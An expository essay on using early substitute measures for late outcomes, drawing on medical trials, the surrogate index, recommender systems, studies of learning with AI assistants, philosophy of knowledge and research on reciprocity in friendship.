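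The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is the standard warning against relying on a substitute measure. Doctors hoped that suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack would prevent sudden deaths. The trial gave encainide, flecainide or a placebo to patients whose extra beats such drugs could suppress, so the treatment worked on the substitute measure. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported that 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The researchers stopped giving the two drugs because of the deaths.

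The drugs probably also affected survival by another route. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the drugs slowed electrical signals through heart muscle that was still short of blood, which can set off dangerous rhythms. The paper also argues that doctors have read too much into the result. Most of the patients had had a heart attack within the previous month, and many had weakened hearts, so the trial did not show that flecainide is dangerous in every kind of heart disease. More generally, whether a substitute fails or succeeds in one setting does not establish how it will perform in others.

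Some substitutes do work, and Taylor and colleagues describe one: the rate at which kidney function declines, which doctors can measure years before a patient needs dialysis. Across 66 trials, a treatment's effect on this rate over three years accounted for an estimated 97 per cent of the variation in its effect on serious outcomes such as kidney failure. It probably helps that nobody reaches kidney failure without a decline in kidney function. In the terms used earlier, the decline is nearly part of the bad outcome, whereas extra heartbeats were only a marker of risk. A developer looking for an early substitute for understanding might therefore do better to test whether a pupil can reason through a new problem than to measure her confidence or the time she spends on the lesson.

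### Predicting nine years from eighteen months

One early measure rarely captures everything that a treatment does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. Their method needs two sets of data: an experiment in which the late outcome hasn't arrived yet, and older records that contain both the early measures and the late outcome. From the records, researchers estimate the average late outcome Y for people with early results s and background characteristics x:

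$$\mu(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S = s, X = x]$$

The surrogate index is a prediction of a later outcome from earlier measurements, based on older records that contain both. Researchers calculate it for everyone in the experiment and compare the averages of the treated and untreated groups. Suppose that in the older records each extra point in maths goes with a 2-percentage-point higher chance of finishing school, and each extra point in reading goes with a 1-percentage-point higher chance. If smaller classes raise maths scores by three points and reading scores by one, the predicted effect on finishing school is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7 percentage points.

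The prediction is right only under three assumptions. Treatment in the experiment must be as good as random, given people's background characteristics. The early measures must together satisfy Prentice's condition, meaning that the treatment affects the late outcome only through them. And people with the same early results and background must have the same average late outcome in both sets of data. This last assumption could fail if, as in an example from a World Bank blog post, a researcher measures the short-term effects of job training in Guatemala and uses Mexican records to predict the long-term effects.

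Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, where nine years of results were available. Over those nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside Riverside's later results and built an index from the records of three other Californian locations. With six quarters of early results, the index estimated the effect at 6.1 points. Assuming that the average effect over those six quarters would last gave 11.7 points, which was too high because the programme's early benefits faded. The index needed a reasonable amount of early data, and with only one quarter it gave an estimate of 1.1 points.

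They could check the answer only because the nine years had passed. If neither dataset includes anyone whose treatment and late outcome are both known, researchers cannot use the data to test whether the assumptions hold. Athey and colleagues give the example of an index that predicts purchases from clicks on informative advertisements. If the company switches to clickbait, clicks and predicted purchases both rise, but nobody is more interested in the product. They suggest adding a second measure, such as time spent on the seller's website. They make the same point about teaching to the test, because several different tests are harder to satisfy by drilling than one. Adding measures reduces the error but may not eliminate it.

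Anderson and colleagues' plan to predict a conversation's eventual outcome from part of it amounts to a surrogate index and depends on similar assumptions. Each conversation would get its own score, but that score is an average over past conversations that looked similar, so it doesn't provide the single-case label that a trial also can't supply. If most people who wrote what the newcomer wrote went on to make friends, her conversation scores well, even if the acquaintance is one of the exceptions. Participants in the platforms' workshop concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, but that even a few are very valuable for checking whether an index can be trusted.

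### Customers who come back

Recommender systems, which choose the videos or articles that a website shows each visitor, already train on early substitutes for late outcomes. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) studies a large platform where the late outcome was whether occasional visitors became frequent ones. Of 2 million occasional visitors, only about 2.3 per cent became frequent within five months. Among those who became frequent during a longer, ten-month period, the median time to do so was 14 weeks. A system rewarded only for that change would have had almost nothing to learn from, and no way to identify which of hundreds of recommendations had caused it.

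The researchers looked for habits in the first four weeks that predicted the change. Given one visitor who became frequent and one who didn't, their model ranked the pair correctly about 69 per cent of the time, where guessing would manage 50. Two habits stood out: viewing a wider range of topics and returning sooner to the homepage. They built each into the reward in a separate version of the system. In the version for topics, the new reward for an item that a visitor viewed was

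$$R = R_{\text{old}} \times e^{5(D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}})}$$

where D measures how varied the visitor's last two weeks of viewing were, with and without the new item. An item that raised D by 0.05 earned about 28 per cent more than before. This also deals neatly with credit assignment, because the change in D belongs to one item by calculation. The homepage version assigned credit more crudely. It multiplied an item's reward by 11 if the visitor came back to the homepage soon enough and found something else worth viewing, whether or not the item was the reason.

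In live experiments, both versions made people visit more often than the existing system did, and the topic version's gain grew during the experiment. This is good evidence that training a system on an early substitute can improve the late outcome that the substitute stands for. Wang and colleagues say they "imagine" that people will return more often as their experience improves, but they did not test whether more frequent visitors were any better off.

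Whether someone comes back is an unreliable sign of friendship or knowledge. A pupil who keeps forgetting what causes the seasons has more reason to repeat the lesson than one who has understood it. The newcomer might open a companion chatbot every night because she has nobody else to talk to, and stop when she makes friends. A platform can also bring people back by sending them notifications. Someone who visits every day and wishes they didn't would count as a success in the recommender's data. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) recommends relying on what users say they want after thinking about it, and treats widespread regret or loss of self-control as a sign that a platform is failing its users.

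## What a delayed test shows about knowledge, and what it misses

A pupil who keeps returning to a lesson may be learning from it or failing to. A test can help show which, but *Learning versus performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) gives a reason not to test her too soon. It distinguishes learning, a relatively permanent change in what a person understands and can do, from performance, which is what a teacher can observe during the lesson. Performance is often a poor guide to learning, so a pupil who answers correctly at the end of the hour may not have learned anything.

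### Keeping it and using it

Schmidt and Bjork (1992), in *New Conceptualizations of Practice*, argued that training should help people perform well in the long term and apply what they practised to related tasks and changed circumstances. Pan and Bjork (2020), in *Mental Model of Human Learning*, call these retention and transfer. If the pupil can still explain the seasons after three weeks, she has retained the lesson. If she can also say which months are winter in Chile, that is near transfer, because the new question closely resembles the one she practised. Far transfer would be working out that a solar panel on her roof, in the northern hemisphere, should stand more upright in December than in June. The engineering courses that followed calculus at the Air Force Academy tested both retention and transfer, though nobody designed them to.

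Success at far transfer is strong evidence that the pupil understood the lesson, but failure is only weak evidence that she didn't. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, notes that people seldom realise without a prompt that a new case calls for a rule they already know. The pupil may understand the seasons but never have connected them with solar panels. A developer who labelled every such failure "counterfeit" would discard much real knowledge, so it would be fairer to give a hint about the height of the sun and ask again.

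### What the wait is for

The main reason to delay a test is that crammed material fades. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006), one group of students studied a short prose passage four times, while another studied it once and then tried three times to write down what they remembered. Five minutes later, the group that only studied recalled more, 83 per cent against 71 per cent. After a week the result had reversed, and that group recalled 40 per cent against 61 per cent for the group that had practised recall.

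The experiment also shows that taking a test is a good way to learn, which psychologists call the testing effect. If pupils take a quiz at the end of the seasons lesson, a good score three weeks later is partly due to that quiz. Two tutors can still be compared if their pupils take the same quiz, but the later scores would overstate what pupils retain without one.

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes rules for delayed tests of people who use AI tools to check whether claims are true. After an interval, people should take a final test with new questions and without the tool or anything equivalent. Researchers should count any earlier test as part of what they are evaluating. They should also state what they are comparing the tool with, because people who practise with it may later do better than people who didn't practise at all but worse than people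 who practised without it.

### Tests without the chatbot

A test can give opposite results depending on whether learners have help while taking it. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, studied records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require the student to read and adjust a graph on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning from word problems fell by 27 per cent relative to graph problems. The researchers also analysed placement tests, using only questions that the platform had assigned at random. Relative to graph problems, students' odds of getting a word problem right fell by an estimated 25 per cent on supervised tests and rose by 85 per cent on unsupervised ones. With those changes,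 a student who would previously have got 60 per cent of word problems right would get about 53 per cent right under supervision and 74 per cent without it.

The 25 per cent figure is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 2 to 44 per cent. The researchers did not observe anyone using a chatbot, and their figures for study time and test results come from different groups of students. Still, a change in the curriculum would probably not lower scores in a supervised room and raise them everywhere else, so chatbots seem the most likely explanation.

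Experiments can establish causes more directly. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online participants a series of fraction problems. Some participants had an AI assistant in a sidebar, preloaded with the answers. The researchers removed it without warning before the last three problems. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57 per cent of those three problems and the control group solved 74 per cent. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, which removed weak participants from the control group but kept those in the AI group who had copied the assistant's answers. In a second experiment, they screened people with a pretest, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

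Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers complete two tasks with a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without the assistant.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They let some students use AI, then tested everyone without it, immediately and again about a week later.

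Barcaui's *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* has the longest delay. Barcaui asked 120 business students in Brazil to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in artificial intelligence, with or without ChatGPT, and 85 of them took a surprise test 45 days later.

| Experiment | When people took the test | Average after learning with AI | Average after learning without AI | Time spent learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
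| Liu and colleagues, second fraction experiment | Immediately | 71% | 77% | Same number of problems |
| Shen and Tamkin | Immediately | 50% | 67% | No clear difference |
| Contractor and Reyes | One week later | 54% | 50% | No clear difference |
| Barcaui | 45 days later | 57.5% | 68.5% | 3.2 hours with AI, 5.8 without |

(The programmers' averages are the ones that Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the study, reports.)

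The undergraduates' gain was 0.28 standard deviations on the immediate test and 0.21 a week later. If AI made no difference, a gap as large as the later one would turn up about 7 per cent of the time. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.21 takes about 356 people per group, according to the sample-size formula given earlier, and this experiment had roughly 105. So some of the gain probably lasted, but this is not certain. The students with AI did not rate their own knowledge any higher than the others did, so a developer who relied on their ratings would have missed the gain.

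Barcaui's test has more serious problems. Each student prepared one topic, but the test covered the whole set, so many of the questions may have been about other students' talks. Nobody checked whether the control group had avoided AI. Barcaui also draws forgetting curves on which the AI group forgets faster, but assumes that everyone started at 100 per cent. Without an early test, we can't know whether the AI group forgot more or learned less to begin with.

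None of these experiments gives much evidence that delaying the test changes the conclusion about AI. Only Contractor and Reyes tested the same people early and late, and the difference between their two estimates could easily be due to chance. The case for waiting rests mostly on older memory research like Roediger and Karpicke's. Waiting did have one practical advantage, since nobody broke the rules on the test a week later. Students with AI access broke the rules more often on the immediate test, and leaving out those who admitted it cuts the immediate gain to 0.15 standard deviations.

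### Why the results differ

Differences in study time explain some of the disagreement. The Brazilian students who used ChatGPT spent 45 per cent less time preparing, whereas the American undergraduates spent about the same time with AI as without it. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap fell from 11 percentage points to 6.5. That adjustment is hard to interpret because using ChatGPT probably caused the AI group to study less.

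The activity that the AI replaced seems to matter at least as much. In the fraction experiments, the control group spent the whole session practising what the last three problems required, while a participant who typed "answer?" into the sidebar got no such practice. The programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors, which they had to fix themselves, compared with one for those who had it. The largest gap on the quiz was on the debugging questions. The undergraduates' AI, by contrast, mostly replaced writing. Those with access spent a smaller share of their time drafting and taking notes and a larger share reading and looking things up, and the test covered what they had read.

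Scores also varied with how people used the AI. In Liu and colleagues' second fraction experiment, participants who said they mainly wanted answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who said they wanted hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, almost the same as the control group. Among the programmers, four who left all the coding to the assistant averaged 39 per cent on the quiz, and seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65 per cent. Two others, who let it write the code and then asked it how the code worked, averaged 86 per cent. Two people are too few to prove anything, but their scores suggest that handing over the work does less harm if people think it through afterwards.

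Contractor and Reyes found a similar pattern. Students who had AI do the work submitted essays that graders rated 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's. A week later, writing without AI, they scored slightly below the control group. Judging from the reported proportions, there were probably only six or seven of these students.

People chose how to use the AI in all these comparisons, so experiments with random assignment give better evidence. Contractor and Reyes identify six that randomly steered learners towards different uses of the same AI tool. In four, getting people to work with the AI instead of delegating to it raised their later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. One of the four is a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with about a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Fan (2026) reports in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that students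 with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48 per cent better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse on the exam that followed. Students with a version that gave hints instead of solutions did 127 per cent better in practice and not detectably worse on the exam.

Fan thinks the results depend on who does the cognitive work, but points out that no experiment has randomized that directly. Researchers can assign a chatbot that gives hints, but a student can still click through them without thinking. There is also no good reason to conclude that AI is generally bad for learning. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, although many of the systems were purpose-built tutors.

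A low score can also mean that the person didn't try. In the first fraction experiment, people whose AI assistant had been taken away skipped 20 per cent of the final problems, while the control group skipped 11 per cent. Participants' pay did not depend on their answers. If the control group would have solved all the extra problems that the AI group skipped, then 9 of the 17 points between the groups reflect willingness rather than ability. Someone who can still do fractions but no longer bothers has lost motivation, but perhaps not knowledge.

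### Remembering the sentence

A pupil who only memorized a sentence about the tilt may still remember it three weeks later and get full marks if the test repeats the question from the lesson. A delayed test detects knowledge that fades but misses knowledge that was shallow from the beginning, because shallow knowledge can last for decades.

In *Verification Learning Theory*, Trattner proposes testing whether someone has learned a rule or only stored an answer by listing several changes to a trial and asking which one would alter the conclusion. In one example, a sports drink improved the performance of trained athletes in a trial, and someone claims that it helps people who rarely exercise. A person might remember only that "the drink works", or might learn to ask whether the people in the trial are like the people in the claim, a rule that also applies to claims about reading apps. Running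 the trial on people who rarely exercise would alter the conclusion, but making it two weeks longer would not. A person can't work this out by copying a verdict on the original claim.

A similar question about the seasons would ask a pupil whether a perfectly circular orbit, an upright axis or a slower spin would almost eliminate them. A pupil who has only memorized the explanation might pick the axis because the word is familiar, so the test needs several such questions that are new to her.

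Even with better questions, a delayed test can't show whether the facts it covers are worth knowing. A pupil drilled in old batting averages could do very well on a delayed test of them. Whoever writes the test has to decide what is worth asking.

### Getting it right by luck

Some right answers are guesses. This is the easiest kind of luck to remove, since it gets rarer with every extra question. Let k be the share of pupils who know the material, g the chance of guessing one answer correctly and n the number of independent questions on the same point. Assuming that pupils who know it never slip, the probability that a pupil with all n right really knows it is

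$$\frac{k}{k + (1-k)\,g^{\,n}}$$

If half the class knows the material and the other half guesses among five options on each question, a pupil who answers one question correctly is 83 per cent likely to know the material. Two correct answers raise that to 96 per cent.

Other luck is harder to detect. Many philosophers used to treat knowledge as true belief held for good reasons, or "justified true belief". Edmund Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) describes people who have justified true beliefs and still don't seem to know. Suppose the pupil asks her tutor how far the Earth's axis is tilted. The tutor has been accurate all year, so she has good reason to trust it, but this time it malfunctions and produces a random number that happens to be correct, 23.4 degrees. Her belief is true and justified, but most people would hesitate to say that she knows the answer.

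Three weeks later she writes "23.4 degrees" and gets the mark. Testing her even later won't show that she came by the belief through luck, because the belief is now as stable as any other. Asking her for reasons won't help much either, because she will say that a reliable tutor told her, and a pupil who does know would say the same.

Asking about many facts helps a little. A tutor that often produced random numbers would usually be wrong, and its pupils would do badly on the rest of the test. So developers can use scores to find out whether a tutor is reliable, and its records to see where an answer came from. But they can't tell from a pupil's answer whether that particular belief is knowledge or a lucky accident. For most practical purposes the difference hardly matters, since a lucky true belief about the tilt of the Earth will serve the pupil just as well. Philosophers have long debated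 whether it matters in other ways.

### The road to Larissa

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates points out that a man who has a correct opinion about the road to Larissa, but has never travelled it, will guide people there as well as a man who knows the way. He says people still prize knowledge more highly because true opinions are like the statues of Daedalus, which were so lifelike that they ran away unless someone tied them down. A person ties down a true opinion by working out why it is true.

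A delayed test checks fairly directly whether the pupil still holds the belief. But she may hold it for a bad reason, such as remembering the tilt because it rhymed with something in a song. A better test would challenge the belief, for instance by telling her that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun. If she has worked out why the tilt causes seasons, she can reply that Chile would then have summer in the same months as she does. Timothy Williamson similarly argues that knowledge is valuable because people who know something are less likely to abandon it when they meet misleading evidence.

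The modern version of Plato's problem is harder to answer. If one tutor is right 90 per cent of the time and another half the time, anyone would rather learn from the first. But when both give a true answer, the first tutor's reliability seems to add nothing, because it was valuable only for making a true answer likely. In Linda Zagzebski's comparison, a good cup of espresso tastes no better for having come from a reliable machine. The same goes for good reasons, if they are valuable only because they tend to lead to the truth. Philosophers call this the swamping problem, because the value of the truth seems to swamp the value of whatever made it likely.

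If the argument is sound, knowledge is worth no more than true belief, so test scores can serve as labels without missing anything of value, even if the test detects only right answers. If the argument is unsound, such a test misses whatever makes knowledge worth more, though the pupil's score would be the same.

### Where the extra worth might be

Alvin Goldman and Erik Olsson, in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge* (2009), reply that someone who got a true belief from a reliable source is more likely to get further true beliefs. The pupil with the better tutor will probably be right about the next question too. This reply suits the proposal to use outcomes well, because the extra value of knowledge then consists of more right answers, which developers can count if they ask enough varied questions over a long enough period. But it also makes the value of knowing one thing depend on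 what a person learns later, so it explains little of that extra value for a pupil who will never ask the tutor anything again.

Ernest Sosa and John Greco argue that knowledge is valuable because it is the knower's own achievement. Sosa compares a belief to an archer's shot. An arrow can hit the target through skill, or because one gust blew it off course and another blew it back. Both shots score the same, but only the skillful one is to the archer's credit. Similarly, a person who knows has reached the truth through ability, which is better than reaching it by luck. A student who pastes a word problem into a chatbot gets the right answer through the chatbot's ability, which is a good reason to remove the chatbot before testing. This account fits ordinary lessons less well, because a child who simply believes a good teacher has done very little, yet seems to know what the teacher said.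 The extra value may also belong to achievement, which Hooker lists as a separate good, rather than to knowledge.

Jonathan Kvanvig concludes in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003) that the special value people look for in knowledge belongs instead to understanding, which is a grasp of how a body of facts fits together. Hooker likewise ranks broad explanatory knowledge above scattered facts. Alison Hills has argued that understanding why something is true involves a set of abilities, such as giving the explanation in one's own words and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. If that is right, a pupil who works out what would happen on a planet with an upright axis is exercising part of understanding itself. Her answer is still only evidence of understanding, but it is much closer to being part of it than a remembered sentence is.

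## What reciprocal behavior shows about friendship, and what it misses

A teacher can test a pupil alone, but a friendship involves two people, and either can be wrong about the other. If developers ask the newcomer about her acquaintance, they learn only what she thinks. They should learn more by looking at what the two do for each other, but people use the word "reciprocity" for several things that don't always occur together.

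Reciprocity can mean that two people name each other as friends. It can also mean that they give and receive in roughly equal amounts, like neighbours who take turns driving their children to school, or that each helps when the other needs it, regardless of who has given more. Suppose a man looks after a sick friend all winter and gets nothing back that year. The two still name each other as friends, and the sick man would do the same for him, but a count of that year's favours would look one-sided.

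### Friends who don't agree that they are friends

Almaatouq, Radaelli and colleagues (2016), in *Are You Your Friends' Friend?*, asked 84 students on a management course to score every classmate from 0 ("I do not know this person") to 5 ("One of my best friends"), with 3 meaning "Friend". The students also predicted the score each classmate would give them. Their predictions closely matched the scores they gave (a correlation of 0.95), and they expected 94 per cent of the people they called friends to call them friends too. The scores classmates gave each other matched much less closely. Among pairs in which at least one student called the other a friend, the correlation was 0.36, and both students did so in only 53 per cent of these pairs.

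The researchers found similar disagreement in five other sets of data. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

| Dataset | Pairs with at least one claim of friendship | Pairs in which both claimed it | Share of pairs | Share of claims returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends and Family (US) | 698 | 315 | 45% | 62% |
| Reality Mining (US) | 82 | 28 | 34% | 51% |
| Social Evolution (US) | 1,596 | 555 | 35% | 52% |
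| Strongest Ties (Europe) | 208 | 102 | 49% | 66% |
| Personality Survey (Middle East) | 3,160 | 1,683 | 53% | 70% |

Newspapers reported that only half of your friends like you. In The Conversation's *Research Check*, the reviewer Sean Murphy explains why this is wrong. Suppose Bill and Sally name each other as friends, and Jim names Bob, who doesn't name him. Half of the pairs are mutual, but two of the three people who named a friend were right. In general, if a share s of the pairs is mutual, the share of claims that the other person returns is

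$$\frac{2s}{1+s}$$

because a mutual pair contains two claims and a one-way pair contains one. For the management students, this turns 53 per cent into about 70. The fair comparison is therefore between the 94 per cent of claims that students expected others to return and the 70 per cent that others did return. (The true figure may be lower. The paper mentions 1,353 claims when it reports expectations, but the pairs it counts contain only 1,188. With the larger number, classmates returned 61 per cent.)

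Students were still clearly overconfident, but some of the disagreement may come from the cut-off for friendship. In the Friends and Family data, people scored each other from 0 to 7, and the researchers counted anything above 2 as friendship. If one person gave a 3 and the other gave a 2, the pair would count as an unreturned friendship, although they seem to agree that they aren't close. People may be much better at telling who their close friends are than these figures suggest.

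Almaatouq and colleagues also examined whether mutual friendship made a practical difference. In a fitness programme for people in the Friends and Family group, a phone app recorded how active participants were. Some participants could see the progress of two "buddies", and some of those participants earned money only when their buddies became more active. Among the 76 people who had buddies, the ratio of activity during the programme to activity before it was higher by an estimated 0.33 when a buddy was a mutual friend. The estimate was 0.24 when only the buddy claimed the friendship, and 0.13, which could easily be chance, when only the participant did.

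This hints that the buddy's view of the friendship matters more than the participant's own. If so, asking only the newcomer would miss the more informative view. But the standard errors are between 0.10 and 0.14, so the three estimates are too imprecise to rank confidently. The friendships also weren't randomly assigned, and getting someone to exercise is only a small part of being their friend.

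Developers may find it more useful that the number of friends two people share is a good clue to whether their friendship is mutual. Given a mutual pair and a one-way pair, a model that used only this number ranked the mutual pair as more likely to be mutual about 81 per cent of the time. This fits Plutarch's observation that a flatterer keeps one's other friends away. Counting shared friends also avoids asking the acquaintance a question that invites a polite lie, though it would be of little use to someone who has just moved to a new city and has no other friends there.

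### Why friends don't keep accounts

An equal number of messages, favours and confidences in each direction may not be a sign of friendship. In *Interpersonal attraction in exchange and communal relationships*, the psychologists Margaret Clark and Judson Mills distinguish exchange relationships, in which people give a benefit in return for one they have received, from communal relationships, such as friendships, in which they give because the other person needs it. They predicted that someone who wants a communal relationship will like a person less for repaying a favour, because repayment suggests that the other person wants only an exchange.

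In one experiment, 96 male students each did a favour for a woman who either repaid it or didn't. Men who had reason to hope for a closer relationship with her liked her less when she repaid them, while men who had reason to expect only an exchange liked her more. So if the newcomer's acquaintance repays every small favour with an equal one the next day, a count of favours would suggest a strong friendship, but the newcomer might reasonably take the repayments as a sign of distance.

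Friends also keep track of different things than strangers do. Clark, Mills and Corcoran counted how often participants looked at a set of lights. Some participants believed that a change in the lights would mean the other person needed help, which the participant could not give. Others believed that a change would mean the other person had contributed to a joint task. The lights never changed. Participants checked more often for a friend's needs than for a stranger's, and more often for a stranger's contributions than for a friend's.

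Participants couldn't help, so they can't have been looking for a chance to do a favour and earn one back. A developer could look for something similar in the newcomer's messages. If the acquaintance asks how her mother's operation went, despite being unable to help or benefit, that is probably better evidence of friendship than many returned favours.

Silk (2003), in *Cooperation without counting*, treats friendship as a puzzle for evolutionary theory. In the standard account, individuals benefit from helping non-relatives only if they notice who fails to return the help and stop helping them. Friends seem to help each other without doing this. In an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Douglas Kenrick describes an especially clear case, the *osotua* partnerships of the Maasai in East Africa. A Maasai herder gives to an osotua partner because the partner is in need,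 and thinks it crude even to mention repayment. But friends do notice gross imbalances, and someone who only takes will eventually lose friends.

A balanced record of help doesn't show that either person was keeping count. Stevens and Duque (2016) point out that help can balance because people feel warmly towards those who are kind to them and are kind in return. Two good friends may give about equally over twenty years without thinking about it. To tell them apart from careful traders, a developer would have to check whether each person helped after receiving a favour or when the other was in trouble.

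### How long to watch, and for what

The measurement window, meaning the period over which developers count, can therefore change the result. Suppose they score balance as

$$1 - \frac{|a-b|}{a+b}$$

where a and b are the numbers of favours each person did. The score is 1 if they did equally many and 0 if only one of them did any. Two colleagues who trade lifts to work, twelve each way in three months, score 1. A man who visits his friend in hospital 30 times in those three months and gets no visits back scores 0 with that friend. If the friend does 25 comparable things for him over the next five years, their score rises to 0.91. A three-month window would rank the colleagues far above the friends, and a system rewarded for balance would learn to promote swaps.

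Watching two people for longer doesn't help show whether they are friends if neither has an unforeseen need during that time. Unity Lansing's *What Friendships are Really About*, an essay by researchers who studied both Maasai partnerships and ranchers, says that the ranchers tended to expect repayment for help with predictable jobs such as branding cattle. It compares friendship to insurance against unforeseeable disasters. Someone who watched two ranchers through several branding seasons might conclude that they were business partners, and then see one of them rebuild the other's barn after a fire and refuse payment.

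A better measure would be how often a person helps when the other needs help and they are able to give it. That requires a record of needs as well as favours, and needs are much harder to observe. The newcomer may not tell anyone that she is struggling. Maasai partners expect each other to ask only when they have to, so a good friend may rarely ask for anything. Developers would also need to know what the acquaintance could have done to help, which means collecting information about someone who may never have agreed to take part.

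Even generous help may have an ulterior motive. The psychologist Daniel Batson suggested that people in the Clark and Mills experiments might have followed the rules of friendship to make themselves liked. In *The Difference between Communal and Exchange Relationships* (1993), Clark and Mills reply that this can't explain all their findings, and that communal and exchange relationships still differ even if some people behave communally for selfish reasons. This is a reasonable defence of the distinction, but the developers still need a way to tell friendship from self-interest, because an acquaintance who wants an introduction also has good reason to be generous and decline repayment.

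### Why trouble is so informative

*Friendship and the Banker's Paradox* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1996) starts from the complaint that banks lend only to people who don't need the money. People in desperate need are the least likely to repay. Our ancestors faced the same problem when they were ill, injured or hungry. They needed help most when they were least likely to repay it, so anyone who helped only in the hope of repayment had good reason to abandon them.

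Tooby and Cosmides think people evolved to solve this problem by becoming hard to replace. If a woman gives her companions something nobody else nearby can, they would lose a great deal by her death, so they have a reason to save her even if they must sacrifice something to do it. Their interest in her survival makes them valuable to her in turn, and the attachment can grow on both sides. A friend of this kind is "deeply engaged" in her welfare. A fair-weather friend, the counterfeit, may behave in almost the same way while times are good.

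This is an evolutionary hypothesis, and Tooby and Cosmides say they know of no experiments on several of the traits that it predicts. But the point about evidence doesn't depend on the evolutionary story. Suppose that, before any trouble, the acquaintance is as likely to be a true friend as a fair-weather one, and that a true friend would help in a crisis 90 per cent of the time and a fair-weather friend 30 per cent. The odds change according to

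$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{this behavior} \mid \text{true friend})}{P(\text{this behavior} \mid \text{fair-weather friend})}$$

If the acquaintance helps in one crisis, the probability of true friendship rises from 50 to 75 per cent, and if he or she helps in a second, it rises to 90 per cent. A refusal in the first crisis would have lowered it to 12.5 per cent. A cheerful message on an ordinary day is about equally likely from a true or a false friend, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and even hundreds of such messages may barely change the probability.

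Some kinds of trouble reveal more about a friendship than others. Tooby and Cosmides say that a person's commitment shows in how much they will give up for each unit of benefit to the other. Almost anyone would hold out a branch to a drowning stranger, since it takes little effort and saves a life, so doing it is weak evidence of commitment, while refusing is strong evidence that commitment is lacking. Nursing somebody through months of illness takes far more effort and may not work, so it is much stronger evidence of commitment.

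It also matters whether the trouble affects what the helper stands to gain. If the newcomer breaks her leg, an acquaintance who wants an introduction to her employer may well bring her dinner every night, because she can still make the introduction. If she loses her job, she can't, so what the acquaintance does then is far better evidence of whether the friendship is real. The two misfortunes might still look equally serious in a dataset of "hard times".

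The difficulty is that such occasions are rare. Suppose the newcomer can expect one really telling crisis every five years, at a random time. The chance that a follow-up lasting t years will include at least one is

$$1 - e^{-t/5}$$

which is about 5 per cent for a three-month study, 18 per cent for one year and 86 per cent for ten. Of a thousand newcomers in the three-month study, around 49 would face a telling crisis, and some of those would be too busy or too miserable to answer a questionnaire about it. For the other 951, the data would consist mostly of ordinary Tuesdays.

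Tooby and Cosmides suggest that people in safe modern societies may have the same problem as the researchers. Because emergencies are rare, people can have many warm contacts and still doubt whether any of them really cares. A company can't arrange emergencies to test its users' friendships. The newcomer could ask for a small but inconvenient favour, such as a lift to the airport at five in the morning, in the spirit of Plutarch's advice to test a friend before needing him. But the acquaintance may see the lift as a fair exchange for an introduction.

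### Loved for what?

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes friendships by what each friend loves in the other. In friendships of use, each values the other for some advantage, as business contacts often do. In friendships of pleasure, they enjoy each other's company, perhaps for their wit. In friendships of character, they love each other for the kind of people they are, and each wishes the other well for the other's own sake. Friendships of use and pleasure tend to end when the advantage or enjoyment does, while friendships of character last as long as both people remain good. Aristotle thinks friendships of character are rare and take a long time to form.

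Some of this suits the use of outcomes well. If different kinds of friendship last for different lengths of time, waiting should help to separate them. Aristotle says that people can't know each other until they have eaten the proverbial amount of salt together. He also notes that complaints about who owes what arise mostly in friendships of use, which agrees with Clark and Mills.

But a friendship of use can last a lifetime if the advantage does, and it isn't necessarily a counterfeit. Two shopkeepers who get on because they send each other customers aren't deceiving anyone if both know that's the reason. A friendship is counterfeit when one person pretends to love another for his character but really loves what he can get from him. Aristotle thinks the victim has more cause for complaint than someone given false coins, because friendship is more valuable than money.

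The philosopher Shelly Kagan describes a businessman who dies contented, believing that his family loves him, his community respects him and his company is thriving. In fact, his wife was unfaithful, his children were nice to him so they could borrow the car, his neighbours wanted his charitable donations, and his business partner was embezzling from the company. Kagan uses the case to argue that how well a life goes may differ from how well off the person is. The businessman's life went badly, but perhaps he was no worse off, because the deception changed nothing in his body or mind.

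Thomas Nagel, in *Death* (1970), thinks that betrayal harms people even if they never find out about it. In his view, finding out makes them unhappy because being betrayed was already bad for them. If Nagel is right, asking the businessman about his wellbeing would miss the harm, however long the researchers waited.

His family's behavior towards him would not have revealed it either, because they were nice to him. A record that included behavior he didn't see might have done better, since an auditor could have caught the partner and a private detective could have caught the wife. The neighbours would have been the hardest to catch. Their only deception was feigning respect, and if he never stopped giving money, they may never have had a reason to act differently from neighbours who did respect him.

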